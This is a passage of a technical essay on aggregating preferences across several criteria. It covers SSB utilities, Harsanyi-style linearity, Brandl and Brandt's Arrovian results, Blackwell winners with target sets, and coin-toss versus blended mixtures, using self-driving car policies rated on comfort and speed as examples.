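This is the averaging formula for mixtures, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. Any preference matrix that is linear in mixtures therefore gives a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility φ. A von Neumann winner is a lottery w with φ(w, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. But Fishburn's theory covers only which lottery people prefer, so φ needn't predict how often they choose it.

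Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that a preference has an SSB utility if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Continuity.* If p is preferred to q, small changes to q don't undo the preference, and the same goes for small changes to p.
- *Convexity.* If p is preferred to both q and r, it is preferred to every mixture of q and r. The same holds with "preferred to" replaced by "worse than", "at least as good as" or "at most as good as".
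- *Symmetry.* If q ties with ½p + ½r, and λp + (1 − λ)r ties with ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p ties with ½r + ½q.

If preferences are also transitive and satisfy *independence*, φ(p, q) is U(p) − U(q) for some linear utility U. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* defines independence to mean that adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two others doesn't change which is better.

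Convexity is the condition that fails in the comfort-and-speed example, where the majority prefers R, an equal mixture of two policies, to either policy alone. If that preference were convex, the majority would prefer R to every mixture of the two, including R itself, which is impossible. Allowing cycles therefore doesn't help explain why people might prefer R.

Brandl and Brandt credit Fishburn and Gehrlein (1987), in *Aggregation Theory for SSB Utility Functionals*, with showing that neither Harsanyi's condition nor stronger versions of it force a weighted sum when the utilities are SSB. Turunen-Red and Weymark (1999) studied the question further in *Linear Aggregation of SSB Utility Functionals*.

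An invented example with two criteria makes the difference visible. Let s₁ and s₂ be one lottery's expected scores, and t₁ and t₂ its rival's, all between 0 and 1. Define the overall preference by

φ = (s₁ − t₁) + (s₂ − t₂) + ½(s₁t₂ − s₂t₁)

This formula is linear in each lottery, and two lotteries with equal scores tie. It also favours any lottery that is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. If x and y are that lottery's leads on the two criteria, the formula becomes x + y + ½(xt₂ − yt₁), which is at least x + ½y because t₁ can't exceed 1.

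Yet φ isn't a weighted sum. If it were, both criteria would need a weight of 1, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 1 against (0, 0). Then (1, 0) would tie with (0, 1), but under the formula (1, 0) leads by ½.

So the three-way choice holds for linear utilities but not for every preference that is linear in mixtures, because such a preference can respect expected scores without being a weighted sum. This can happen even without cycles, since the preferences in the example agree with a ranking of lotteries by (2 + s₂)/(2 − s₁). They violate independence. A 70% chance of (1, 0), with (0, 0) otherwise, beats a certain (0, 1), since the ratios are 1.54 and 1.50. Mixing each option equally with (0, 0) changes the ratios to 1.21 and 1.25, which reverses the order.

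### Arrow's conditions

The example concerns one fixed pair of criteria. Brandl and Brandt consider rules that must give an overall preference for every admissible set of criterion preferences, as Kenneth Arrow did in his work on voting. They write about voters, but the result applies to criteria too. Both the criterion preferences and the overall one must have SSB utilities, and the rule must satisfy two of Arrow's conditions:

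- *Pareto optimality.* If p is at least as good as q on every criterion, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better on some criterion, it is better overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall preferences among mixtures of some options depend only on the criterion preferences among those mixtures.

The set of admissible preferences must also be *rich*. It must treat all options alike and include both complete indifference and the reverse of every preference in it. For any admissible preference and any four or fewer options, another admissible preference must agree with it on the mixtures of those options and rank some further option below all of those options.

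The first theorem adds *anonymity*, the condition that exchanging the preferences of two criteria never changes the result. With at least four options, such a rule exists only if each criterion's preferences are based on *pairwise comparisons*. After rescaling, φ(i, j) is then always 1, 0 or −1, so it shows which option is better but not by how much.

The second theorem assumes a rich set of preferences of this kind but not anonymity. With at least five options, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives imply that the rule is a weighted sum with fixed positive weights. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal.

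Suppose we draw an option from each of two lotteries, and a criterion with probability proportional to its weight. Under such a rule, the lottery more likely to supply the option that this criterion favours is better overall. The result is a strong one for weighted sums, but it assumes overall linearity, because the rule is allowed to return only preferences with an SSB utility.

Ignoring margins is a drawback for criteria, because a car that is slightly faster would get the same advantage on speed as one that is twice as fast. Survey percentages such as 0.70 and 0.61 don't fit the theorem directly, though one could treat each person's answers on each criterion as a separate voter and average over them. Anonymity is also much less attractive for criteria than for people, since few people would want collision risk and smoothness to be interchangeable.

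The rule also creates cycles among lotteries, even when there is only one criterion and it simply ranks the outcomes. Suppose a is better than b, b than c, and c than d. Let lottery p give c for certain, let q give a with probability 2/5 and d otherwise, and let r give b with probability 3/5 and d otherwise. Counting a tie as half a win, p beats q with probability 0.60, q beats r with 0.52, and r beats p with 0.60. Brandl and Brandt do not consider this irrational, because every set of options still has a best mixture. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence of such preferences.

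### Fairness, and whether it applies to criteria

The most famous objection to Harsanyi concerns fairness. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) challenges the assumption that society's utility is linear. Suppose two people need a treatment and there is only one dose. Giving it to the first person yields (1, 0), giving it to the second yields (0, 1), and society regards these as equally good. Linearity then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. He accepted linear utilities for individuals, and his objection does not apply to respect for expected scores.

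Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal turned this intuition into a theory in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals but weaken independence for society, so that welfare becomes a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The product of the two expected scores, in the last row of the table, is a simple example. It values the coin toss at ¼ and each certain allocation at 0. SSB utility can't accommodate Diamond's view, because a coin toss that is better than both of its outcomes violates convexity, as R does.

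Harsanyi replied in 1975 that moral choices under risk must meet the same standards of rationality as personal ones. Another common reply is to count fairness as part of the outcome, so that getting the dose by lottery differs from getting it through favouritism. Linearity then no longer implies that the coin toss is worthless. But this reply, like adding a criterion to the list, preserves the theorem by changing what it applies to.

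A better reply appeals to dominance, the principle that a lottery can't be better than an option if none of its possible results is better. However the coin lands, society considers the result exactly as good as giving the dose to the first person, so by dominance the coin toss isn't better either. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) shows that this kind of principle, applied across the possible states of the world and combined with the paper's other axioms, implies that society maximizes expected utility. Diamond's defenders have to say that the chance itself matters, even after one person has gone without the dose.

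This complaint is hard to apply to criteria, because a car that always favours comfort isn't treating speed unfairly. It makes sense if the criteria stand for different groups of users, each caring about one criterion. A single user might also like a mixture for reasons other than fairness, such as variety, but then the dominance argument needs an answer.

Replacing persons with criteria also weakens Harsanyi's side of the argument. If everyone is indifferent between two policies, overruling them seems to need a justification, because their lives are at stake. But when a reader prefers X to Y, no one is overruled. The reader cares about getting accuracy and readability together, which expected scores don't capture. This is an objection to respect for expected scores, not to overall linearity. For criteria, it seems to me much more convincing than Diamond's.

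### What the utilities measure

Sen also complained that the theorem has no independent concept of the utilities it adds up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) reply that one can start with an observer who already has such a concept and assume that this observer's judgments extend to lotteries in the way Harsanyi requires. The complaint also matters in practice for criteria, because ordinary measurements may not be the linear utilities in the first assumption. If speed is measured in miles per hour, for example, the average speed of a lottery needn't reflect how good the lottery is for speed, because going from 20 to 30 may matter more than going from 70 to 80.

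The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that Harsanyi's results fail to extend from risk to uncertainty, where society can't in general respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known. The theorem applies to a car that tosses a fair coin, which is a case of risk, but it may not apply if the experts who score safety and speed disagree about how often it rains.

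Finally, real people often violate independence. Many choose a sure prize over a larger one that is only likely, then switch to the larger prize when the chances of both shrink in the same proportion, a pattern Maurice Allais described in 1953. Brandl and Brandt cite such findings as a reason to do without the axiom. A model fitted to human comparisons has to predict these choices even if, as defenders of expected utility can argue, they are mistakes.

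## The case for linearity only within each criterion: the Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues keep the averaging formula for comparisons on a single criterion and drop it for overall preferences. Their argument starts from the example in the first section, where R is an even mixture of the comfort policy A and the speed policy B, and a majority prefers R to either policy alone.

They suggest that people like R because it does acceptably on both criteria. (Bhatia and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, and the next section asks whether R's victory really follows from the scores on comfort and speed.)

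Nobody could have predicted the result from overall comparisons of A and B, because those comparisons yield only one number, the 60% who prefer A. That number would be the same if A were slightly better than B on both criteria, in which case mixing in some B would make the car worse. To tell the two situations apart, one has to ask people which car is more comfortable and which is faster.

Bhatia and colleagues give two reasons for asking these narrower questions. First, they require assuming only that preferences are linear on comfort and linear on speed, with no assumption about how people combine the two. Second, the answers should be more accurate. "Which of these cars would you take?" is a complicated question, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people use simple heuristics to answer complicated questions.

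Neither reason shows that people do average within a criterion. The assumption that they do seems fair for speed, at least if people judge one trip at a time, but it is harder to believe for predictability, one of the five criteria in the driving study. A car that tosses a coin to choose between two perfectly predictable styles is not very predictable, and people might well rate it below either style. Linearity on that criterion rules out such a rating, for the same reason that overall linearity rules out R.

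### Target sets and distances

Suppose there are d options and k criteria, with a preference matrix Pʲ for each criterion j. Linearity within each criterion gives every pair of mixtures a score vector:

P(π₁, π₂) = (π₁ᵀP¹π₂, …, π₁ᵀPᵏπ₂)

Ideally, a mixture would be a von Neumann winner on every criterion, meaning that it scores at least ½ on each one against any rival. No mixture of A and B achieves this, because only A wins on comfort and only B wins on speed.

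So someone has to decide which score vectors are good enough, and these make up the *target set* S. Raising a score must never take a vector out of S. For their main results, Bhatia and colleagues also require S to be convex, meaning that the average of two acceptable vectors is acceptable. They give two examples for comfort and speed. S₁ contains the vectors with at least 0.40 on each criterion. S₂ contains those with at least 0.30 on each and a sum of at least 0.90.

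A car can satisfy either set without satisfying the other. One that scores 0.80 on comfort and 0.32 on speed satisfies S₂, since its total is 1.12, but it is too slow for S₁. A car that scores 0.42 on both satisfies S₁ but not S₂, because its total is only 0.84.

If some mixture has an acceptable score vector against every rival, the target is *achievable*. Often no mixture does, and then one looks for the mixture that comes closest. The distance from a score vector u to the target is the distance to the nearest acceptable vector:

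ρ(u, S) = min_{v in S} ‖u − v‖

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector. Most of the results below use the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change in any one score. In this norm, (0.42, 0.42) is 0.03 away from S₂, because adding 0.03 to each score brings the total to 0.90. Adding up the changes instead gives a distance of 0.06.

A *Blackwell winner* is a mixture whose greatest distance from the target, over all rivals, is as small as possible:

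π* minimises max_{π′} ρ(P(π, π′), S)

Only the d unmixed rivals need checking. Because preferences are linear within each criterion, the score vector against a mixed rival is an average of the score vectors against its components, and an average of points is never further from a convex set than the furthest of them.

### Two familiar winners as special cases

With a single criterion and the target [½, 1], the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner. The minimax theorem guarantees a mixture that scores at least ½ against everything, so the smallest possible distance to the target is zero.

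A weighted sum of criteria is also a special case. For weights w₁ to w_k, take the target

S_w = {r : w₁r₁ + … + w_kr_k ≥ ½}

The weighted total of a mixture's scores against a rival is its probability of beating that rival in the combined matrix P(w). A von Neumann winner of P(w) therefore has all its score vectors in S_w, so its distance from S_w is zero. Conversely, any mixture at distance zero wins at least half the time against every rival in P(w), so it is a von Neumann winner. This holds for any norm, because a distance of zero in one norm is zero in all of them.

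Anyone who believes in a weighted sum can thus adopt the framework without giving anything up. But S_w is an odd-looking set of acceptable scores. Unlike S₁, it allows a gain on one criterion to make up for an equal loss on the other, however low the other score falls. With equal weights on comfort and speed, for example, it contains (0.95, 0.05).

### Two options in total opposition

Bhatia and colleagues prove that some Blackwell winners are beyond the reach of weighted sums. Their example has two options and two criteria. Everyone prefers option 1 on the first criterion, and everyone prefers option 2 on the second:

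P¹ = [½, 1; 0, ½]  P² = [½, 0; 1, ½]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) The target is [½, 1]², meaning at least ½ on both criteria. Let p be the weight on option 1. The mixture's scores are

- against option 1: (p/2, 1 − p/2)
- against option 2: (½ + p/2, ½ − p/2)

Against option 1 the mixture falls short on the first criterion by (1 − p)/2. Against option 2 it falls short on the second criterion by p/2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = ½:

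| Weight on option 1 | Scores against option 1 | Scores against option 2 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 0 | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |

The even mix is the only Blackwell winner, at distance ¼, but no weighted sum of the criteria singles it out. In the combined matrix, option 1 beats option 2 with probability w₁. If w₁ is more than ½, the only von Neumann winner is option 1, and if w₁ is less than ½, it is option 2. If w₁ is exactly ½, every entry of the combined matrix is ½, so every mixture is a von Neumann winner and the even mix is just one of infinitely many. Adding criteria on which the two options tie still doesn't produce a weighting that singles out the even mix.

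The example proves that target sets can express goals that fixed weights can't, but it gives no reason to think that people have such goals. Someone who weighs the two criteria equally is indifferent between the even mix and either option alone, so the preference for mixing comes entirely from the target. The even mix isn't a comfortable winner either, since it loses to each option by 75 to 25 on one criterion.

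### Approachable in repeated play, unattainable in one shot

The target set comes from David Blackwell, who asked in 1956 what becomes of the minimax theorem when a game pays out a vector instead of a number. When the payoff is a number, as in the von Neumann argument earlier, it makes no difference which player commits first, but it can when the payoff is a vector. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example. One player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the other chooses y from the same range, and the payoff is (x, y). The player choosing x wants the two numbers to be equal. That player can copy y when moving second, but when moving first has no choice of x that works for every y.

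Copying also works in the two-option example. If the player knows that the rival will put weight p on option 1, the player can do the same, and the score vector is then (½, ½), which is in the target. So a player who moves second can always reach distance zero, while a player who moves first cannot guarantee a distance below ¼.

Blackwell showed that repeating the game removes the disadvantage of moving without knowing the rival's choice. A target set is *approachable* if a player who remembers earlier rounds but doesn't know the rival's next choice can bring the average score vector as close to the set as desired. As Abernethy and colleagues state the theorem, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when a player who sees the rival's choice first could always get a score vector in the set.

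In the example, suppose the player has used the even mix for some time against a rival who always offered option 1. The average score vector so far is (0.25, 0.75), and the nearest point of the target is (0.50, 0.75), so the whole gap is on the first criterion. Under Blackwell's method, the player responds by offering option 1, which scores at least ½ on that criterion whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps offering option 1, every new score vector is (½, ½) and the average moves towards the target. If the rival changes to option 2, the player's scores on the second criterion drop, and in time the player changes as well.

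With more criteria, the player weights each one in proportion to its current gap and plays a von Neumann winner of the weighted sum. The player repeats this with new weights as the gaps change.

The average converges fairly slowly. Its distance from the target after T rounds is at most 2L/√T, where L is an upper limit on the length of the payoff vectors (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026, *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*). In the two-option example L is 1, so the distance is at most 0.20 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

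A closed convex target that contains (½, …, ½) is approachable for any preference matrices, because copying the rival always produces that vector. But approachability concerns a long-run average, so it doesn't help a company that must choose one policy for its cars before it knows what they will be compared with. Bhatia and colleagues point out that combining preferences is usually a one-shot problem like this, so they keep Blackwell's target but replace his long-run average with the worst-case distance from it.

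### How many comparisons it takes

The preference matrices have to be estimated from people's answers. Bhatia and colleagues assume that each answer concerns a random pair of options on a random criterion. Their *plug-in estimator* replaces each unknown probability with the observed share of wins, then calculates the Blackwell winner as if those shares were exact.

They measure the error of the result by how much further it is from the target than the true winner is, taking each distance against the rival that makes it largest. Suppose no entry in the estimated matrices is off by more than e. Every score is an average of entries, so it is also off by at most e. If distance is measured in the maximum norm, the distance of any mixture from the target is off by at most e as well. At worst, the estimator picks a mixture that looks e closer to the target than it is, over a true winner that looks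 e further away than it is, so the error is at most 2e.

From this they show that the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√((d²k/n) log(cdk/δ))

where n is the number of answers and c is another constant. To bring the error down to ε, one needs about d²k/ε² answers, apart from the logarithm. The formula makes sense, because there are d(d − 1)k/2 separate probabilities to estimate, and each takes about 1/ε² answers.

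Five driving policies form ten pairs, so comparing them on five criteria means estimating 50 probabilities. With 50 answers for each probability, or 2,500 in all, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.07 at most. Halving it takes 10,000 answers. Asking about k criteria takes k times as many answers as asking only for an overall verdict, though one person who has watched two cars can answer several questions about them.

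The guarantee limits the plug-in winner's distance from the target, but the mixture itself can still be very different from the true winner. Suppose there is one criterion, and option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.51. If the sample estimate is 0.49, the plug-in winner changes from option 1 alone to option 2 alone, even though option 2 is only 0.01 from the target.

If the norm adds up the shortfalls on all criteria instead of taking the largest, the guarantee requires about d²k³/ε² answers, which is 25 times as many when there are five criteria.

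For the target [½, 1]ᵏ and the maximum norm, Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can manage with fewer comparisons, apart from constant factors and the logarithm. Their proof compares two imaginary populations. In both, most of the options come in opposed pairs, like the pair in the example above. In the first population, options 1 and 2 tie with everything on every criterion, so either meets the target exactly. In the second, these two options are very slightly opposed to each other. No mixture is best for both populations. Only comparisons between these two options, on the two criteria where they differ, help distinguish the populations, and random questions rarely produce such comparisons.

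This lower bound holds only with at least four options, at least two criteria and a number of answers of the order of d⁴k. Ignoring constants, 100 options and five criteria would require 500 million answers, whereas the upper bound starts to apply at around 50,000. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the condition on the number of answers to the particular populations in their proof and leave improving it as an open problem. They give a similar bound for other targets with flat sides, provided that the target involves a real trade-off between at least two criteria and the sample is large enough.

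Some problems need fewer answers than the worst case. One example is a cycle of d options on one criterion, where each option beats half of the others with probability 0.75 and loses to the other half with the same probability. The von Neumann winner gives all the options equal weight, so errors in separate entries of the preference matrix partly cancel. In large samples, about d/ε² answers are enough, instead of d²/ε².

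### Finding the winner

Once the matrices are estimated, finding the Blackwell winner is a convex optimisation problem. If two mixtures have worst-case distances of 0.10 and 0.30, a half-and-half combination has a worst-case distance of at most 0.20. Because of this convexity, if no small change to a mixture reduces its worst-case distance, no other mixture has a smaller one.

When the target sets a minimum score tⱼ for each criterion and distance to it is measured in the maximum norm, finding the Blackwell winner is a linear program. Solving it gives the smallest number s, and the weights π, for which the mixture scores at least tⱼ − s on every criterion j against every option. With five policies and five criteria, there are 25 of these inequalities, and a computer solves the program almost instantly.

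For targets with curved boundaries, Bhatia and colleagues describe two iterative methods. The first uses only the distance from a score vector to the target, and the second also uses the nearest point in the target. With d options, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to d in the first method and to log d in the second, so the extra information is valuable when there are many options. Both methods keep a separate weight for every option, which is impossible when the options are all the answers a chatbot might give. Zhang and colleagues note that this work did not produce an algorithm that can train modern language models, and they propose an entropy-regularised version for that purpose.

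Because the target is convex, a mixture is never worse by this measure than the average of its components. That suits the passengers who like R, but others might prefer a car that always drives the same way, even if a little too slowly. No convex target can represent their dislike of mixing itself.

### Who chooses the target?

Every result so far takes the target set as given. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether the choice of a good target set could be automated. For their experiment, they wrote two by hand before collecting any data. The first required at least 0.40 on low collision risk, 0.20 on speed and 0.30 on each of the other three criteria. The second required at least 0.25 on every criterion and a total of at least 0.90 for low aggression and low collision risk. The thresholds reflect a concern for safety, but someone equally concerned could have picked different ones.

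Small changes in the thresholds can matter a great deal. In the two-option example, let the target require t₁ on the first criterion and t₂ on the second. Setting the two shortfalls equal gives

t₁ − p/2 = t₂ − ½ + p/2, so p = ½ + t₁ − t₂

This holds as long as the target is out of reach (t₁ + t₂ is more than ½) and the thresholds differ by no more than ½. Under these conditions, the winning mixture depends only on the difference between the thresholds. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30 give option 1 a weight of 0.70, and so do thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70, although they look far stricter. Changing the difference can produce any mixture, from option 1 alone to option 2 alone, so whoever sets the target in this example is in effect choosing the winner.

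One way to avoid choosing a threshold for each criterion is to use the same one for all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the maximum norm, the value of this shared threshold doesn't affect the winner as long as it is at least ½. The Blackwell winner is then the mixture whose lowest score, over all criteria and all rivals, is as high as possible. One advantage of this rule over equal weights is that listing a criterion twice doesn't change the result, whereas a weighted sum would count that criterion double. But equal thresholds are still a value judgment, because they treat losing on collision risk as no worse than losing on quickness, and few passengers would agree with that.

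One could also learn the target from people by asking for their overall verdicts on several mixtures with known score vectors, then looking for a set that fits the answers. People would again have to answer the complicated overall question that the separate criteria were meant to replace, and the method works only if their verdicts depend on nothing but the score vectors. It might still save effort, because a target learned from a few mixtures would apply to all the others.

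Another difficulty is that the scores are shares of respondents. A score of 0.40 on collision risk means that 40% of respondents thought this car less likely to crash than its rival. The score doesn't measure how often the car crashes, so a target set can't require fewer than one crash in a million miles. It also doesn't show whether the rival was a sensible car.

Suppose the list contains a fast car and a cautious one. Everyone finds the cautious car safer and the fast car quicker, so with the target [½, 1]² the winner is an even mix of the two. Now add a parked car, which everyone agrees is the safest and slowest of the three. Against the parked car, a mixture's safety score is half the weight it gives to the parked car. Against the fast car, its speed score is half the weight it gives to the fast car. To keep both scores close to ½, the mixture must split all its weight evenly between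 these two cars. The Blackwell winner is now a coin toss between the fast car and the parked car, and the cautious car gets no weight.

Weighted sums are no better here, since any weighting that favours safety selects the parked car outright. Asking people which car they prefer overall would have avoided the problem, because nobody would choose a parked car to reach a destination. The parked car would lose every overall comparison, so the von Neumann winner would give it no weight. The designer could strike the parked car from the list, or add arriving at all as a third criterion. Thresholds below ¼ would also allow some weight on the cautious car. But someone would first have to notice the problem, and they couldn't do so from the answers about safety and speed alone.

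## What people compare when they compare mixtures

Suppose a company wants to know whether passengers prefer R, the even mixture of the comfort policy A and the speed policy B, to A alone. It could toss a coin for each passenger, then show them a drive by whichever policy came up alongside a drive by A. It could describe the coin toss and ask passengers to choose between R and A before the toss. Or it could build a car that switches between the two policies during every trip. The results may differ, because passengers judge a single draw in the first case, a lottery in the second, and a blend of the two driving styles in the third.

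### A single draw

If passengers judge one draw from each mixture, linearity follows from the law of total probability, with no assumption about their psychology. Under this law, the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. So if 60% of people prefer A to B, R beats A with probability 0.45, as in the first section.

The law applies to any question with two possible answers, so overall verdicts are as linear as verdicts on comfort or speed. However passengers combine the criteria, their rule gives B some probability of beating A, and the average depends only on that probability.

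The draw has to be independent of who is judging. Suppose the car recognised each passenger and always drove in the style that passenger preferred. Against A, it would tie for the 60% who prefer A and win for everyone else, scoring 0.70. Against B, it would score 0.80. This car beats both policies, but it isn't a mixture of them in the relevant sense. In the contextual version of the dueling-bandit problem, it would be a separate policy with its own row in the matrix.

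### The lottery itself

A passenger who chooses before the coin toss is choosing a lottery, and may like or dislike it for reasons that don't apply to either outcome. In that case, linearity is an assumption about people that could be false. The usual defence is that rational people maximise expected utility, but that alone doesn't imply the averaging formula.

A passenger who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B also prefers A to R and R to B, because the utility of R is halfway between those of A and B. If 60% of passengers have these preferences and the other 40% have the opposite ones, R beats B with probability 0.60 and beats A with probability 0.40. The averaging formula predicts 0.55 and 0.45.

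In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) notes the same feature in the random expected utility model, where each choice follows a utility function drawn at random. The choice depends only on which lottery has the higher expected utility, not on how much higher it is. A is therefore as likely to be chosen over a mixture of A and B as over B itself.

So a population can violate linearity in mixtures even though each of its members maximises expected utility. It can also fail the earlier test, which requires a mixture's win rates against its components, weighted by each component's share, to average one half. With weight ¾ on A, the mixture's win rates would still be 0.40 against A and 0.60 against the other component, and their weighted average would be 0.45.

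Expected utility does rule out R winning a majority against both policies. Leaving ties aside, each passenger who follows it prefers R to exactly one of the two, so R's win rates against A and B add up to one. If R beats both, some passengers must prefer the lottery to either of its outcomes.

### A blend in time

A car that switches styles during the trip is a new option. People's preferences between A and B don't determine how they will judge it, and they can prefer it to both without violating linearity, just as they can prefer a car that always drives at a moderate speed.

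A simple model shows why people might like the blend. Suppose each car has a level of comfort and a level of speed, both between 0 and 1. These levels are properties of the car, not probabilities of winning a comparison. Let A be (0.9, 0.2) and B be (0.2, 0.9), and let the overall value be the product of the two levels. A and B are then each worth 0.18. If a blend that spends half the trip in each style has the average level on each criterion, its levels are (0.55, 0.55) and it is worth 0.3025. A coin toss between A and B is worth only 0.18, because each outcome is worth 0.18.

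The gap of 0.1225 exists because the coin toss never gives a passenger reasonable comfort and reasonable speed on the same trip. The expected product of two quantities is the product of their averages plus their covariance. Here the covariance is −0.1225, since whichever policy comes up is good on one criterion and bad on the other.

Other ways of combining the levels give different results:

| Overall value | A or B alone | Coin toss | Blend |
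|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two levels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.3025 |
| Lower of the two levels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two levels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Higher of the two levels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Someone who wants a car to be excellent at one thing dislikes the blend, and someone who averages the levels is indifferent. The model also leaves out any discomfort from switching between driving styles. Under the product rule, the blend is still preferred as long as its comfort stays above 0.18/0.55, or about 0.33. That leaves a fair margin for jolts, though frequent switching might well use it up.

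### What the two definitions say

Dudík and colleagues define the von Neumann winner as a mixture from which a single option, drawn at random, has at least an even chance of beating any rival in a duel. This suits a search engine, whose users see one page of results at a time and needn't know that it came from a mixture. Under this definition, a mixture's chance of beating a rival is the weighted average of its options' chances, so it is linear in the mixture's weights.

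Bhatia and colleagues also use single draws to define preferences on one criterion. Their p(π₁, π₂; j) is the probability that an object drawn from π₁ beats an object drawn independently from π₂ on criterion j. They state the linearity of this probability as an assumption, but it follows from their definition. Defining overall preferences the same way would make them linear too, yet they say that overall preferences may fail to be linear even when preferences on every criterion are.

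They criticize the von Neumann winner for relying on a strong hypothesis about how people evaluate lotteries (distributions over objects), but it relies on one only if people do evaluate the lotteries. When they explain why a majority prefers R, they describe it as a policy that does acceptably well on both comfort and speed. No single draw from R does that, but a blend over time does, and the mixed cars in their driving study did switch policies during a drive.

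This ambiguity affects the argument for assuming linearity only within each criterion. If people compare single draws from the mixtures, their preferences are linear both on each criterion and overall. Overall linearity can fail if they compare blends, but then linearity on each criterion needs separate evidence. If everyone finds A more comfortable than B, presumably everyone also finds A more comfortable than an equal blend of the two. The blend would then score 0 on comfort against A, whereas the averaging formula gives 0.25. Lotteries have the same problem if people compare them by expected comfort.

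Linearity on a criterion is more plausible for blends when people are unsure which car is better. If the probability of calling one car more comfortable than another is ½ plus half the difference in their comfort levels, A scores 0.85 on comfort against B, and the blend scores 0.675, the average of 0.85 and 0.50. This is the linear link from the dueling-bandit literature, applied to one criterion.

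### Averaging before or after combining

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have a standard way of describing the difference between the coin toss and the blend. They study programs that learn by trial and error and receive a separate reward for each of several objectives. To choose between policies, they apply a utility function u to the rewards, and have to decide whether to average first. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives both formulas:

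- Scalarised expected returns: u(E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ])
- Expected scalarised returns: E[u(Σₜ γᵗrₜ)]

Here rₜ is the list of rewards at step t, γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over everything random. The sum of the discounted rewards is the *return*. The first formula averages the returns and then combines the objectives, while the second combines the objectives in each run and then averages. Averaging first is usual in multi-objective planning and reinforcement learning, and combining first is more common in the theory of multi-objective games.

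*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the ranking of two policies reverses depending on whether we average the returns before or after combining the objectives. One policy has one and a half times the expected return of the other on both objectives, but the combined value of its return is zero in every run. This would happen, for instance, if the utility were the product of the two returns and the policy earned 3 on one objective and 0 on the other, with each objective equally likely to get the 3. The policy would average 1.5 on each objective, but its utility would always be 0, while a policy that always earned 1 on both would have a utility of 1.

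The survey recommends averaging first when the policy will run many times and the returns accumulate, for example because the same person uses it each time. It recommends combining first when the policy will run only a few times or each run serves a different person. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives medical treatment as an example of the second case. Each patient faces a trade-off between a cure and its side effects, and cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. A similar choice arises when searching for designs that perform well under uncertainty, and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the two formulas as special cases of that choice.

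There is also a third possibility, which is to apply the utility function to each reward as it arrives. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that all three methods agree when the utility is linear, but can lead to different optimal policies when it isn't. With the levels of comfort and speed from above and the product as the utility, they give:

| When passengers combine comfort and speed | Coin toss before each trip | Blend within each trip |
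|---|---|---|
| At each moment of the drive | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| At the end of each trip | 0.18 | 0.3025 |
| After averaging over many trips | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |

The blend is therefore better than the coin toss only for people who judge each trip as a whole. It has no advantage for a passenger who judges every moment separately, because at any moment the car is driving in only one of the two styles. It also has no advantage for a commuter who is content if the trips are comfortable and fast on average.

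Averaging over trips is hard to justify for a taxi service, where each trip may carry a different passenger. A passenger who arrives late gets no benefit from someone else's fast ride. Even for one commuter, being early on Tuesday may not make up for being late on Monday. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to decide whether to average first or combine the criteria first, because it implies that overall utility is a weighted sum of the criteria, which gives the same result in either order.

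### Why an even mixture can't beat both its components

R's majority over both A and B can't come from its scores on comfort and speed if preferences on each criterion are linear and the overall verdict on two options depends only on the score vector between them. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the majority does come from those scores. The derivation below is new.

Let z be the probability that A beats B on some criterion. By linearity on that criterion,

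- R beats B with probability ½z + ½ × ½ = ½z + ¼
- R beats A with probability ½ × ½ + ½(1 − z) = ¾ − ½z
- so A beats R with probability 1 − (¾ − ½z) = ½z + ¼

The first and last results are equal on every criterion, so R has the same score vector against B as A has against R. For example, if A scores (0.9, 0.1) against B, both vectors are (0.7, 0.3).

Suppose a rule f turns score vectors into overall probabilities. Comparing R with B gives the same score vector as comparing A with R, so f must assign the same probability to R beating B as to A beating R. The probabilities that R beats A and that R beats B therefore add up to one, and they can't both be more than one half. This holds for any number of criteria and any rule f, even one that isn't a weighted sum.

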